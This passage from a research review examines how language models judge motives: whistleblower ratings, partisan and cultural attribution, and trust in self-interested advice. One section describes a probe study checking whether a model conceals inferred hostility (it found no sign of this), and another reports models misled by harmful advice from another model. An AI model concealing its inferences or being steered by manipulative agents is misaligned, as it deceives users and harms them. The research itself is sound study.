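The table shows how the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

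| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |

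The models' ratings of Bauer's character largely matched people's. Across the four versions of the story, each model's average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the smaller group's. But a correlation over four averages can be high despite substantial disagreement. Llama's was 0.92, yet it rated Bauer's character almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated going to the newspaper 0.68 points higher.

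Models and people differed much more on the motives. Every model inferred from the report that Bauer wanted to help others, but people on average did not. The statements don't specify which others, so some people may have thought that a silent Bauer was trying to help Schmitt. People also saw more hostility in a doctor who reported, mainly when the report went to the newspaper. Their average hostility rating was 3.68 for the newspaper and 2.06 for silence. The models' averages for the newspaper ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

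Gemini and gpt-oss, however, judged the silent doctor more harshly than people did. They rated the doctor's self-interest at 4.78 and 4.64, respectively, well above the human average of 3.80, and also rated the doctor's character as worse. Both models distinguished between good and bad conduct more sharply than people did, and rated only the doctor who reported more favorably.

Suspected hostility was also more weakly linked to the models' ratings of Bauer's character than to people's. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives. For most models, the difference ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher.

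The wording of the story also made little difference to the models' ratings. The larger human group read a version in which they heard about the events only some time later, and rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller group did. When Wu and Dreher gave the models both versions, with simulated respondents to match each group, the duty ratings changed by at most 0.07 points. The two human groups also differed in age and in how they were recruited, so the wording may not explain the difference between their ratings.

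Wu and Dreher are cautious about the links between motives and character. The models gave all three duty statements the top score in 45% to 71% of their answers, which makes links between ratings hard to measure. The links are also only correlations, so they don't show that a judgement about motives led to a judgement about character. The study used a single story and doesn't establish why the models differ from people.

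It also doesn't show who is right, because Bauer is fictional and has no real motives. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, but a model that had only absorbed human observers' judgements would have absorbed that suspicion too. If these models err, they err by being too charitable, so inheritance from human observers can't fully explain their judgements.

### Does the model hide its suspicions?

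*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models: Google's open model Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models. The Claude models rated a doctor who reported the fraud 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did on helping others, and 0.08 to 1.71 points lower on hostility.

A model could rate hostility low because it infers little hostility, or because it infers more but has learned not to report it. To distinguish these explanations, Wu and Shi trained probes to read each motive from Gemma's hidden state just before it gave a rating. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then put the probe's reading and Gemma's rating on a common scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one (duty is paired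 with hostility, and helping others with self-interest).

| Motive | Inside, told hospital | Rating, told hospital | Inside, told authorities | Rating, told authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The two readings differed by no more than the margin of error for self-interest and hostility, so there is no sign that Gemma was concealing a suspicion. Gemma rated duty and helping others far higher than its hidden state would suggest. The probe could detect hostility. When the story said outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. But a probe reads only one direction in the hidden state and may miss other traces of a motive. Wu and Shi also couldn't look inside the Claude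 models, so the explanation may not apply to those models.

Wu and Shi also compared people's free-text explanations with Gemma's. In another of Brotzeller's studies, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers, and explained his actions in writing. They mentioned hostility in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on whether and where he reported the misconduct. Gemma, completing the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to", mentioned it at most 1% of the time. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma mentioned hostility 55% to 93% of the time.

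So Gemma can infer hostility but seems to do so only when given a reason for it, whereas some people suspect hostility without one. Gemma also rated Bauer as eager to help others without any stated reason, so general caution about inferring motives doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The free text gives less support to the idea that Gemma exaggerates virtue. When Stephan reported inside the company, a wish to help others appeared in 87% of Gemma's answers and 49% of people's. When he went to the regulator, it appeared in 19% of Gemma's answers and 54% of people's. Duty appeared less often in Gemma's answers than in people's wherever he reported. When he kept quiet, a wish to help someone appeared in 13% of Gemma's answers and 53% of people's, which fits the suggestion that people sometimes see silence as loyalty to a colleague.

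### Where could the charity come from?

One possible cause is that people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly in the training text. Whistleblowers who write about what they did, for example, probably stress duty and the people they protected. Models may have learned more from these accounts than from onlookers' suspicions. That could also explain why some models judged the silent doctor harshly, since people who keep quiet about fraud have little reason to publish a defence. If this is the cause, models should already judge motives charitably after pretraining, and should be most charitable about acts that people like to write about.

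Post-training could also make models more charitable about motives if raters dislike answers that accuse people of malice. If so, the charity should be weak in a pretrained model and strong in its post-trained version. Wu and Shi compared the two versions of Gemma, but the pretrained version's ratings hardly differed between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite, so the comparison was uninformative. The probes found no more hostility inside the pretrained version than inside the post-trained one, which is weak evidence against post-training having removed it.

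There is better evidence that post-training makes models less like people in general. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Pretrained models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small on average, but among Alibaba's instruction-tuned models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The paper doesn't report results for motives separately.

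Prompts may not undo the effect. Even when the prompt assigned a selfish role, pretrained models predicted people's decisions better in 100 of 106 comparisons in the bargaining and negotiation games that Shapira and colleagues studied.

Finally, the models may use the rating scale differently from people. A stretched or shifted scale could explain some of the gaps in size, but not why hostility ratings fell for three of the five models and rose for people. Gemma also mentioned hostility less often than people did in free text, where there is no scale.

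All three causes could contribute. A study could separate them by collecting written explanations from pretrained and post-trained versions of several models and having people classify the motives without knowing which version wrote each explanation. It could also use real acts with known incentives. For example, researchers could secretly pay some participants to report a cheating partner and pay others nothing. The results would show whether people are too suspicious or the models' explanations are too charitable.

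### Do models discount what people say when they have something to gain?

A model that assumes people have good motives is easy to mislead if it also believes people who benefit from being believed. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models take such motives into account.

In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player had a harder picture with the same answer, and saw either the first player's advice or the first player's own answer, secretly observed. The first player could use advice to mislead the second, especially when they were competing, but couldn't do so with a private answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, shifted their estimates further towards the private answer than towards the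 advice. When the models reasoned step by step, they shifted further towards both, and usually much further than people did.

The second experiment compared models with a formula for how far to trust a recommendation. The formula assumes that speakers care about

λL + (1 − λ)S

where L is what the listener gains from following the recommendation, S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). Suppose that a bad investment would cost the listener 1 and earn the speaker a commission of 2. A speaker with λ = 0.2 gets 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 and recommends it. A speaker with λ = 0.8 gets −0.4 and doesn't. A recommendation from the second speaker is therefore better evidence that an investment is good.

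Models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four kinds of speaker, ranging from a stranger to a lover, with four levels of reward for the speaker. In separate conversations, they rated how benevolent each speaker was and how attractive each reward was. Wu and colleagues put these ratings into the formula and compared its predictions with the models' judgements. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and at least 0.79 for three other large models. It was lower for models trained to reason at length: about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user rather than deciding for itself, its judgements barely depended on who was speaking or what they stood to gain.

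These correlations measure whether a model trusts some speakers more than others by roughly the right amounts. A model that believed everyone slightly too much could still score well.

In the third experiment, three models judged products from 300 real sponsorship messages in YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations with the formula fell below 0.2, and several were near zero. Part of the drop may be because every speaker was a paid promoter, so their incentives probably varied less than in the second experiment. But adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised GPT-4o's correlation from −0.01 to 0.31 in one condition, and most of the other correlations also rose significantly. The models could take some account of the speaker's interests but often didn't unless prompted.

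*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) found the same weakness in six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Another model advised them on 24 tasks, which involved downloading a game without catching a virus, choosing a bargain without falling for a scam, and picking the safe fix for a piece of software. Harmful advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, from about 70%. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave harmful ones an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

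Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust, which they think may come from training on human ratings. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points. A program that made them assess the advised action separately, and track how trustworthy the adviser seemed, recovered 36.4 points. Both methods also made the models benefit less from good advice. Unlike in the test with sponsorship messages, though, the models had no information about what the adviser stood to gain. Like Gemma with the whistleblowers, they seem not to have suspected bad motives without a stated reason.

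In haggling, both sides obviously have something to gain. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models bargain over goods such as rice and soap, and had GPT-5.2 rate how readily they believed each other on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means weighing claims critically. When only one side knew the other's price limit, the uninformed side averaged 2.25 to 2.69. When neither side knew, the averages were 1.44 to 2.05. The models were most trusting when the other side was best placed to mislead them. The uninformed side still took 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, apparently because it opened with ambitious offers.

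These experiments concern products, prices and advice. None tests whether models discount the reasons people give for their own past conduct, which matters more for inferring values. Researchers could test this with the colleague who blames the train for his lateness, once when his bonus depends on the excuse and once when he has nothing to gain from it. A model that allows for self-interest should believe him less when his bonus is at stake.

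## How do models describe the motives of political opponents?

The whistleblower in the last section's experiments had no political affiliation. People judge someone's motives differently when that person belongs to a rival group, and in much political writing, one side describes the other. A model trained on that writing could learn each side's view of its opponents, including mistakes about their motives.

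### How people see their opponents

In *Naive Realism in Everyday Life* (1996), the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out naive realism in three steps. Take a woman who supports a new tax on petrol:

1. She believes that she sees the tax as it really is, and that her opinion simply follows from the facts.
2. She expects other reasonable people to agree with her once they have the same facts and have thought about them.
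3. If they still disagree, she concludes that they lack the facts, that they are too lazy or irrational to reason from them, or that ideology or self-interest has biased them.

The kindest explanation a person can give for her political opponents' views is that they lack information. If they have heard the facts and not changed their minds, she can't use that explanation, so she has to suppose that something is wrong with them.

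Waytz and colleagues studied a harsher attribution, that opponents act from hatred. They report 661 American, 995 Israeli and 1,266 Palestinian participants across five studies, though the two American samples add up to 616. In the first study, Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other in conflicts between the two. The researchers defined love as empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own members, and hate as dislike, hatred and indifference towards the other party's members. Israelis and Palestinians rated people's motives on each side for supporting violence across the border between Gaza and Israel.

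| Who gave the ratings | Scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans | 1–7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 1–4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 1–4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups rated love as a stronger motive than hate for their own side and hate as the stronger motive for the other side, although the Palestinians rated the two almost equally for their own side. In another sample, Israelis who saw more hate than love in Palestinians were somewhat less willing to negotiate (correlation −0.23).

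Waytz and colleagues suggest two causes. People may want to think well of their own group. They may also see a lot of their opponents' anger but little of their affection for each other, which people mostly show among friends and family. The second cause could affect writing too, since an outsider writing about a rival group will mostly have seen its anger.

The offer of a small cash prize reversed the pattern in the last study, in which 331 Americans rated their own party and then the other one. Some of them were offered $12 if their ratings came closest to what the other party's members had said about their own motives (Waytz and colleagues, supplement). Without the offer, people rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. With it, they rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70.

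However, the offer rewarded people for guessing how their opponents describe themselves, and people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly. A Democrat who thinks Republicans are full of hate and won't admit it would still enter a high number for love. The offer made people slightly more optimistic about reaching an agreement, which suggests that some changed their minds, but it had no clear effect on their willingness to negotiate. The studies show that the two sides' accounts conflict, but not which is closer to the truth. Waytz and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that aggression between groups comes at least as much from love of one's own group as from hatred of the other.

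The asymmetry may also depend on how threatened people feel. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025), a follow-up study with Republicans and Democrats, found that people who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively but did not rate their own party differently.

Opinions are easier to check than motives because people can report them directly. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about their attitudes to green products and how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment by 1.49 standard deviations. They thought the typical Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supports them. Republicans misjudged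 Democrats by only 0.24 standard deviations. The difference between the parties might change, or even reverse, on another topic.

### Three requests with different right answers

The table lists three ways to ask a model about partisans' motives and gives a right answer for each, based on the American ratings above, which combine both parties.

| Request | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what a party's members think | What do Republicans say drives them in conflicts with Democrats? | What Republicans would say: more love than hate |
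| Speak as a partisan | Answer as a Democrat: what drives Republicans? | What Democrats would say: more hate than love |
| Judge in the model's own voice | What drives Republicans? | Their actual motives, which neither set of ratings establishes |

The answer "mostly hate" is therefore wrong for the first request but right for the second, where the model is supposed to imitate a bias.

### Describing a party's views

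Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested the first kind of request on opinions. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves and both parties on scales for issues such as abortion and defence spending. Six models placed the parties on the same scales for ten issues. On health insurance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance:

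| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Where members placed themselves | 4.90 | 3.10 |
| Where people placed the party | 5.13 | 2.88 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed the party | 6.90 | 2.30 |
| Where Llama 2 70B placed the party | 7.00 | 3.00 |

People slightly exaggerated the difference between the parties, and the models exaggerated it much more. Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a number, γ:

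placement of a party = its members' average + γ × (its members' average − the other party's average)

A γ of 0 means the placement is exact. On health insurance, the two parties' members differ by 1.8 points and GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2 points too high, so its γ is 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.1. For people's placement of Republicans, γ is 0.13. Across all ten issues, γ averaged 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models.

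A single issue can change these averages a lot, because γ can become very large when the parties hardly differ. On women's roles, the party members' averages were only 0.27 points apart, and people's γ was 3.26. Leaving out that issue lowers people's average γ to 0.13 and raises GPT-4's from 0.89 to about 1.0, which makes the models' exaggeration look even larger compared with people's.

Jeoung and colleagues explain the exaggeration by the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a group by whatever sets it apart. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population, so people overestimate how many Irish people are red-haired. In the same way, an opinion a is representative of Republicans if

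P(a | Republican) ÷ P(a | Democrat)

is large, even if few Republicans hold it.

The comparison could overstate how much the models exaggerate, for two reasons. The models placed "the party", which may be more extreme than its voters, although people answered the same question and exaggerated less. The survey also goes back to 1948, and the number of answers (nearly 35,000 for one issue) suggests the comparison pools many years. People placed the parties as they were at the time, but a model would presumably describe more recent parties, which are further apart.

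The researchers also tried three prompts that help people correct this error. They explained the heuristic to the model, asked it to give reasons, or explained the heuristic after its first answer and asked for a revision. They scored each model by how much more often it gave the most distinctive answer for one party than for the other, divided by the share of that party's members who gave that answer. GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the survey answers. All three prompts also lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2, but explaining the heuristic raised Llama 3 8B's score from 11 to 17. The score also falls if a prompt only makes a model's answers more varied, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the placements are more accurate.

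Newer work suggests another reason for such errors. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. But when placing a single party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the lowest level.

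The models were right 95.6% of the time once the prompt included the correct levels, so they could use the scale. Attia and Chudziak point out that writers often say one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but rarely say by how much. A model that has learned only the order of the parties has to guess the distances between them. It may overestimate those distances, as in the American study, but Attia and Chudziak also cite work in which models placed extreme parties too close to the middle.

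### Speaking as a partisan

Models can also exaggerate a partisan's views when they role-play one. Lira Luttges and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat. On a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, the simulated Republican scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The simulated Democrat scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Even so, the simulated Republican's answers were closer to those of real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were, and Democrats guessed more accurately after talking to it for ten minutes.

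A convincing partisan also needs the right beliefs about the other side, including the false ones. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether long life stories help. They had pretrained models answer interview questions from an oral history project as imaginary people, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. This produced about 41,000 life stories, many of them thousands of words long. The researchers then gave a model one story at a time and had it answer surveys as that person. They measured three gaps:

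- The hostility gap is how much better a party's members rate its morality, intelligence and other traits than its opponents do.
- The subversion gap is how much more willing to undermine democracy a party seems to its opponents than to its own members.
- The meta-perception gap is how far people overestimate the strength of the other party's feelings, for example by thinking that it dislikes them more than it does.

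The table gives the study's figures for Republicans. A short profile lists facts such as party, age and income. In the last row, GPT-4o predicted each answer from notes that models playing experts, such as psychologists, wrote about a life story.

| | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.61 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, short profile | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.77 |
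| Llama 3.1 70B, life story | 1.02 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, short profile | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, life story | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o, expert notes | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Partisans simulated from only a short profile were hardly hostile. Llama's partisans even believed that the other party viewed them more favourably than it actually did. Life stories helped most with the meta-perception gap, but the hostility gap was still about 40% too small, and Llama's subversion gap barely changed.

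GPT-4o's simulated partisans showed a hostility gap close to the human one, but their answers varied too little. The gap divided by the spread of the answers was 3.76 for GPT-4o and 2.26 for people. A model can therefore get the average misperception right but wrongly give it to nearly every simulated partisan.

The aim in this study is to predict what partisans will say, so a model succeeds by reproducing their misperception. The misperception also matters for working out what they value. Suppose a woman believes the other party would ignore the courts as soon as it won, so she votes for a leader who ignores a court ruling. A model that includes this belief can infer that she values fair rules but thinks her opponents have already abandoned them. A model that assumes she sees her opponents accurately would have to conclude that she cares little about the courts.

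A partisan character's belief about her opponents' motives would be an error in a model's own answer about what the other party intends. It would also be an error in advice to a negotiator, because an adviser needs to know what the other side will accept and not only what the negotiator's own side fears. A developer who trains a model to play a realistic partisan would have to make sure that the partisan's beliefs don't affect the model's other answers.

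### Do models expect reasonable people to agree?

Research on the false-consensus effect comes close to testing naive realism in models. This effect, which Lee Ross and two colleagues described in 1977, is people's tendency to think their own choices are more common than other people think they are. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) gave four of Ross's stories to four models from 2023 and 2024. The models played 40 imaginary students who had each chosen one of two options, and estimated what percentage of people would make the same choice.

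The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimates for an option were when the student had chosen it than when the student had chosen the other one.

| Choice | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Sign a release form at a supermarket or refuse | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
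| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against a space programme | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 tests, though usually smaller than in people. Some difference is reasonable, because one's own choice is evidence about what others choose. Someone who starts by treating every possible split between the two options as equally likely should estimate, after choosing, that two-thirds of people would do the same. Someone who chose the other option should estimate that only one-third would disagree with them, so the difference would be about 33 points, which is larger than people's in any of the stories. Real people know more than this about each other, so a smaller difference would be sensible, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

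Choi and colleagues had to assign the choices because the models nearly always picked the same option when allowed to choose. For example, all 40 of GPT-4's students preferred to write the paper alone. The study therefore measures what models expect of a student who has made a choice, not whether they expect people to share the opinions the models give as assistants.

The estimates also changed easily with the prompt. When the prompt included an argument against the student's choice in the supermarket story, Claude's difference went from 25.5 to −29.5. An argument for one side apparently raised the estimate of that side's popularity, whatever the student had chosen. Asking models to reason longer reduced the effect in some cases and increased it in others.

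The false-consensus effect concerns how many people agree, but naive realism also includes explanations for why others disagree. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used questions from a survey that 526 American voters answered in 2019, before and after reading balanced policy briefings and discussing the issues. Some questions were about whether people on the other side don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly, two of the explanations in Ross and Ward's third step. Five models answered the same questions in the role of these voters, before and after reading the briefings.

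People became 0.21 points less hostile to the other side on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile, whichever party they belonged to. The voters simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, about five to seven times the human change, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models relied on stereotypes of partisans instead of simulating how the briefings would affect a person.

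In a further experiment, the simulated voters read about pasta, gardening or chess instead of policy, and GPT-5.1's and Gemini's voters each became 0.75 points less hostile. This result complicates that conclusion, because even irrelevant text can change the models' answers by more than the real event changed people's. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the policy briefings made GPT-5.1's voters 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's 0.61 points less hostile. The real voters in 2019 also heard from experts and met people who disagreed with them, which may have softened their views more than the briefings did.

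### Judging in the model's own voice

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks a language model to answer the love-and-hate questions, either as a partisan or in its own voice. Indirect evidence suggests that pretraining teaches models to favour the speaker's own group. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-2 and two small Llama models continued sentences about "we" more positively than matching sentences about "they". The researchers could reduce the difference by altering the connections most responsible for it, but this also made the models worse at language in general. The result concerns tone, not motives, and a model that continues a "we" sentence is imitating a writer who belongs to the group.

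Assistants may be more even-handed, because some written rules for their behaviour require it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, includes sample answers to the question of why conservatives and liberals disagree so much. The bad answer describes conservatives as closed-minded and liberals as naive. The good answer cites conservatives' greater concern for loyalty and authority, liberals' greater concern for care and fairness, and the influence of social identity and the media. A model that followed this example would describe both sides' motives charitably, much as the models Wu and Dreher tested described a whistleblower's.

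A model can be polite to both sides and still judge them inconsistently. According to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), replies that people wrote with a model's help stayed cooperative in tone towards both allies and opponents, but tended to support the position of the post they answered. If assistants treat questions about motives in the same way, a Democrat and a Republican who each complain about the other party could both have their suspicions confirmed.

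Researchers could check whether a model judges in its own voice by asking it the questions from Waytz and colleagues and varying only the party the user claims to support. If it does, it should give both users the same ratings. But consistent ratings could still be wrong, since a model could misjudge both parties in the same way.

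## Whose way of explaining behaviour do models learn?

Partisans disagree about why people behave as they do, and so do people from different cultures. An American manager might blame a colleague's lateness on carelessness, while a Chinese manager who knows the same facts might be quicker to mention the colleague's workload. A model trained on human writing could pick up either habit, or both.

### How explanations differ between cultures

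In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller asked children and adults in India and the United States to explain other people's bad behaviour. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, 8- and 11-year-olds in the two countries did not differ. Among 15-year-olds and adults, Americans more often cited the person and Indians more often cited the situation. A textbook from Macmillan summarises Miller's results with a simple ratio:

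dispositional share = explanations citing the person ÷ explanations citing the person or the situation

The share was higher among Americans than among Indian Hindus. The gap was wider for adults than for children, so children probably learn their culture's style of explanation from the people around them. A model could learn it too, but only if the difference also appears in writing.

Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng showed in *Culture and cause* (1994) that culture affects how people explain behaviour. In 1991 Gang Lu, a Chinese student at the University of Iowa, shot several people dead. Morris read about the killings in English-language campus newspapers and Peng in Chinese ones. According to Lumen Learning, Peng noticed that the Chinese papers emphasised the killer's circumstances, such as his bad relationship with his supervisor and the easy availability of guns in America.

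The two psychologists then analysed reports in the *New York Times* and the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States. The English reports gave more dispositional explanations, and the Chinese reports more situational ones. A Chinese newspaper might want to excuse a Chinese killer, so Morris and Peng also looked at a second crime. According to Scrapbox's *基本的な帰属のエラー*, a Japanese wiki page, this was a similar shooting in Michigan by an American postal worker, and the newspapers differed in the same way.

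Both newspapers had readers in the same country, so the difference was associated with language and readership rather than location. Training on both would expose a model to two kinds of explanation for the same killings. Morris and Peng also found that American and Chinese students saw different causes in social events but not in physical ones, so the difference seems to concern people rather than causes in general.

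Other newspaper comparisons gave more mixed results. Lee, Hallahan and Herzog found fewer dispositional explanations in Hong Kong than in the United States, but the difference was smaller in editorials than in sports articles. *News reporting in the West and the East* compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun* and found a difference in reports of adult crime, but none in reports of youth crime or media scandals. Results from experiments on people also conflict, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Self-Enhancement Mentality or Cognitive Preferences?*, describe the existing results on culture and attribution as inconsistent.

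*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) treats the difference as part of a broader contrast between "holistic" East Asian thinking, which looks for causes in the whole setting, and "analytic" Western thinking, which concentrates on the object or person. East Asians consider character too. In a 1999 review, Incheol Choi, Richard Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan concluded that dispositional thinking is widespread, and that cultures differ mainly in how much attention people pay to the situation. *Culture and Causal Cognition* similarly says that East Asians explain behaviour by an interaction between a person's dispositions and the context.

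A model that often explains behaviour by character in a test could still be highly sensitive to circumstances. Paying attention to circumstances can make a dispositional explanation more likely as well as less. If a colleague arrives on time during a rail strike, for example, an observer who notices the strike has more reason to think he is conscientious.

### What a model should learn from mixed text

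A model that predicts text perfectly would not settle on one culture's style. It would use every clue in the prompt about who is likely to be writing, and explain behaviour as those writers do:

P(explanation | prompt) = Σ P(culture | prompt) × P(explanation | culture, prompt)

where the sum runs over cultures. Suppose that American writers blame character in 70% of their accounts of lateness and Singaporean writers in 50%, and that Americans wrote 95% of the English accounts and Singaporeans the rest. These numbers are invented. If a prompt in English gives no other clue, the model will blame character in 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69% of its answers. A Singaporean who asks in English would then get a nearly American answer, unless the prompt mentions something Singaporean.

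On this account, the language of a prompt matters only as evidence of the writer's culture, so a line such as "I live in Chengdu" could matter just as much. This prediction may not hold after post-training, since the assistant might explain behaviour the same way in every language.

### The same questions in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave each model the same psychological measures in English and in Chinese, and collected 100 responses per language. For the attribution measure, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how much personality and the environment had caused it. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the models attributed behaviour more to the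 situation in Chinese and more to the person's disposition in English, as the studies of people predict.

Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects across the whole study were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards compare a difference between averages with the spread of the answers:

d = (average in one language − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. When one model answers the same question 100 times, the standard deviation reflects only the randomness in that model's answers. This can be very small, so a tiny difference in the ratings can produce a large d. More repetitions also can't show whether the result would hold for other stories, and the attribution measure had only 12 stories.

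Lu and colleagues also found that the effect was easy to change. Adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts moved the models' answers towards those they gave in Chinese. This fits the idea that the language of a prompt is one of several clues that shape a model's answers.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models on a few items and did not release their materials. To test attribution themselves, they wrote 30 stories, each with four statements to rate from 1 to 7, and gave them to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. They also had the models give reasons for their ratings.

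Averaged over the eight models, ratings in Chinese were 0.02 points higher than in English, which was not a statistically significant difference. Five models showed no significant difference. Ratings from GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were each 0.18 points lower in Chinese, while those from Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were 0.57 points higher. Sun and Wang conclude that the tendencies Lu and colleagues reported are specific to particular models and tasks.

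Sun and Wang do not state whether a higher rating means more emphasis on character or on the situation. Either way, Qwen moved in the opposite direction from GPT and ERNIE, so the three cannot all have followed the human pattern. GPT and ERNIE, the two families that Lu and colleagues tested, did move in the same direction. If higher ratings mean more emphasis on character, Sun and Wang partly reproduced Lu and colleagues' result, though with much smaller effects (d of 0.19 and 0.17).

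The study's instructions may also have hidden a difference. The published sample prompt tells models not to assume personality traits or environmental conditions that the story leaves out, and to answer 4, the neutral rating, when details are missing. Correspondence bias consists largely of assuming traits without enough evidence, so a model that followed these instructions would have had little opportunity to show it in either language.

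According to a summary of the experiment, the models also had to respond as an "average Chinese person". If that instruction appeared in both languages, it could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for, as a similar line did in Lu's study. However, Sun and Wang report that a second version of the prompt, without a role, did not produce significantly different results.

### Crossing language with the model's origin

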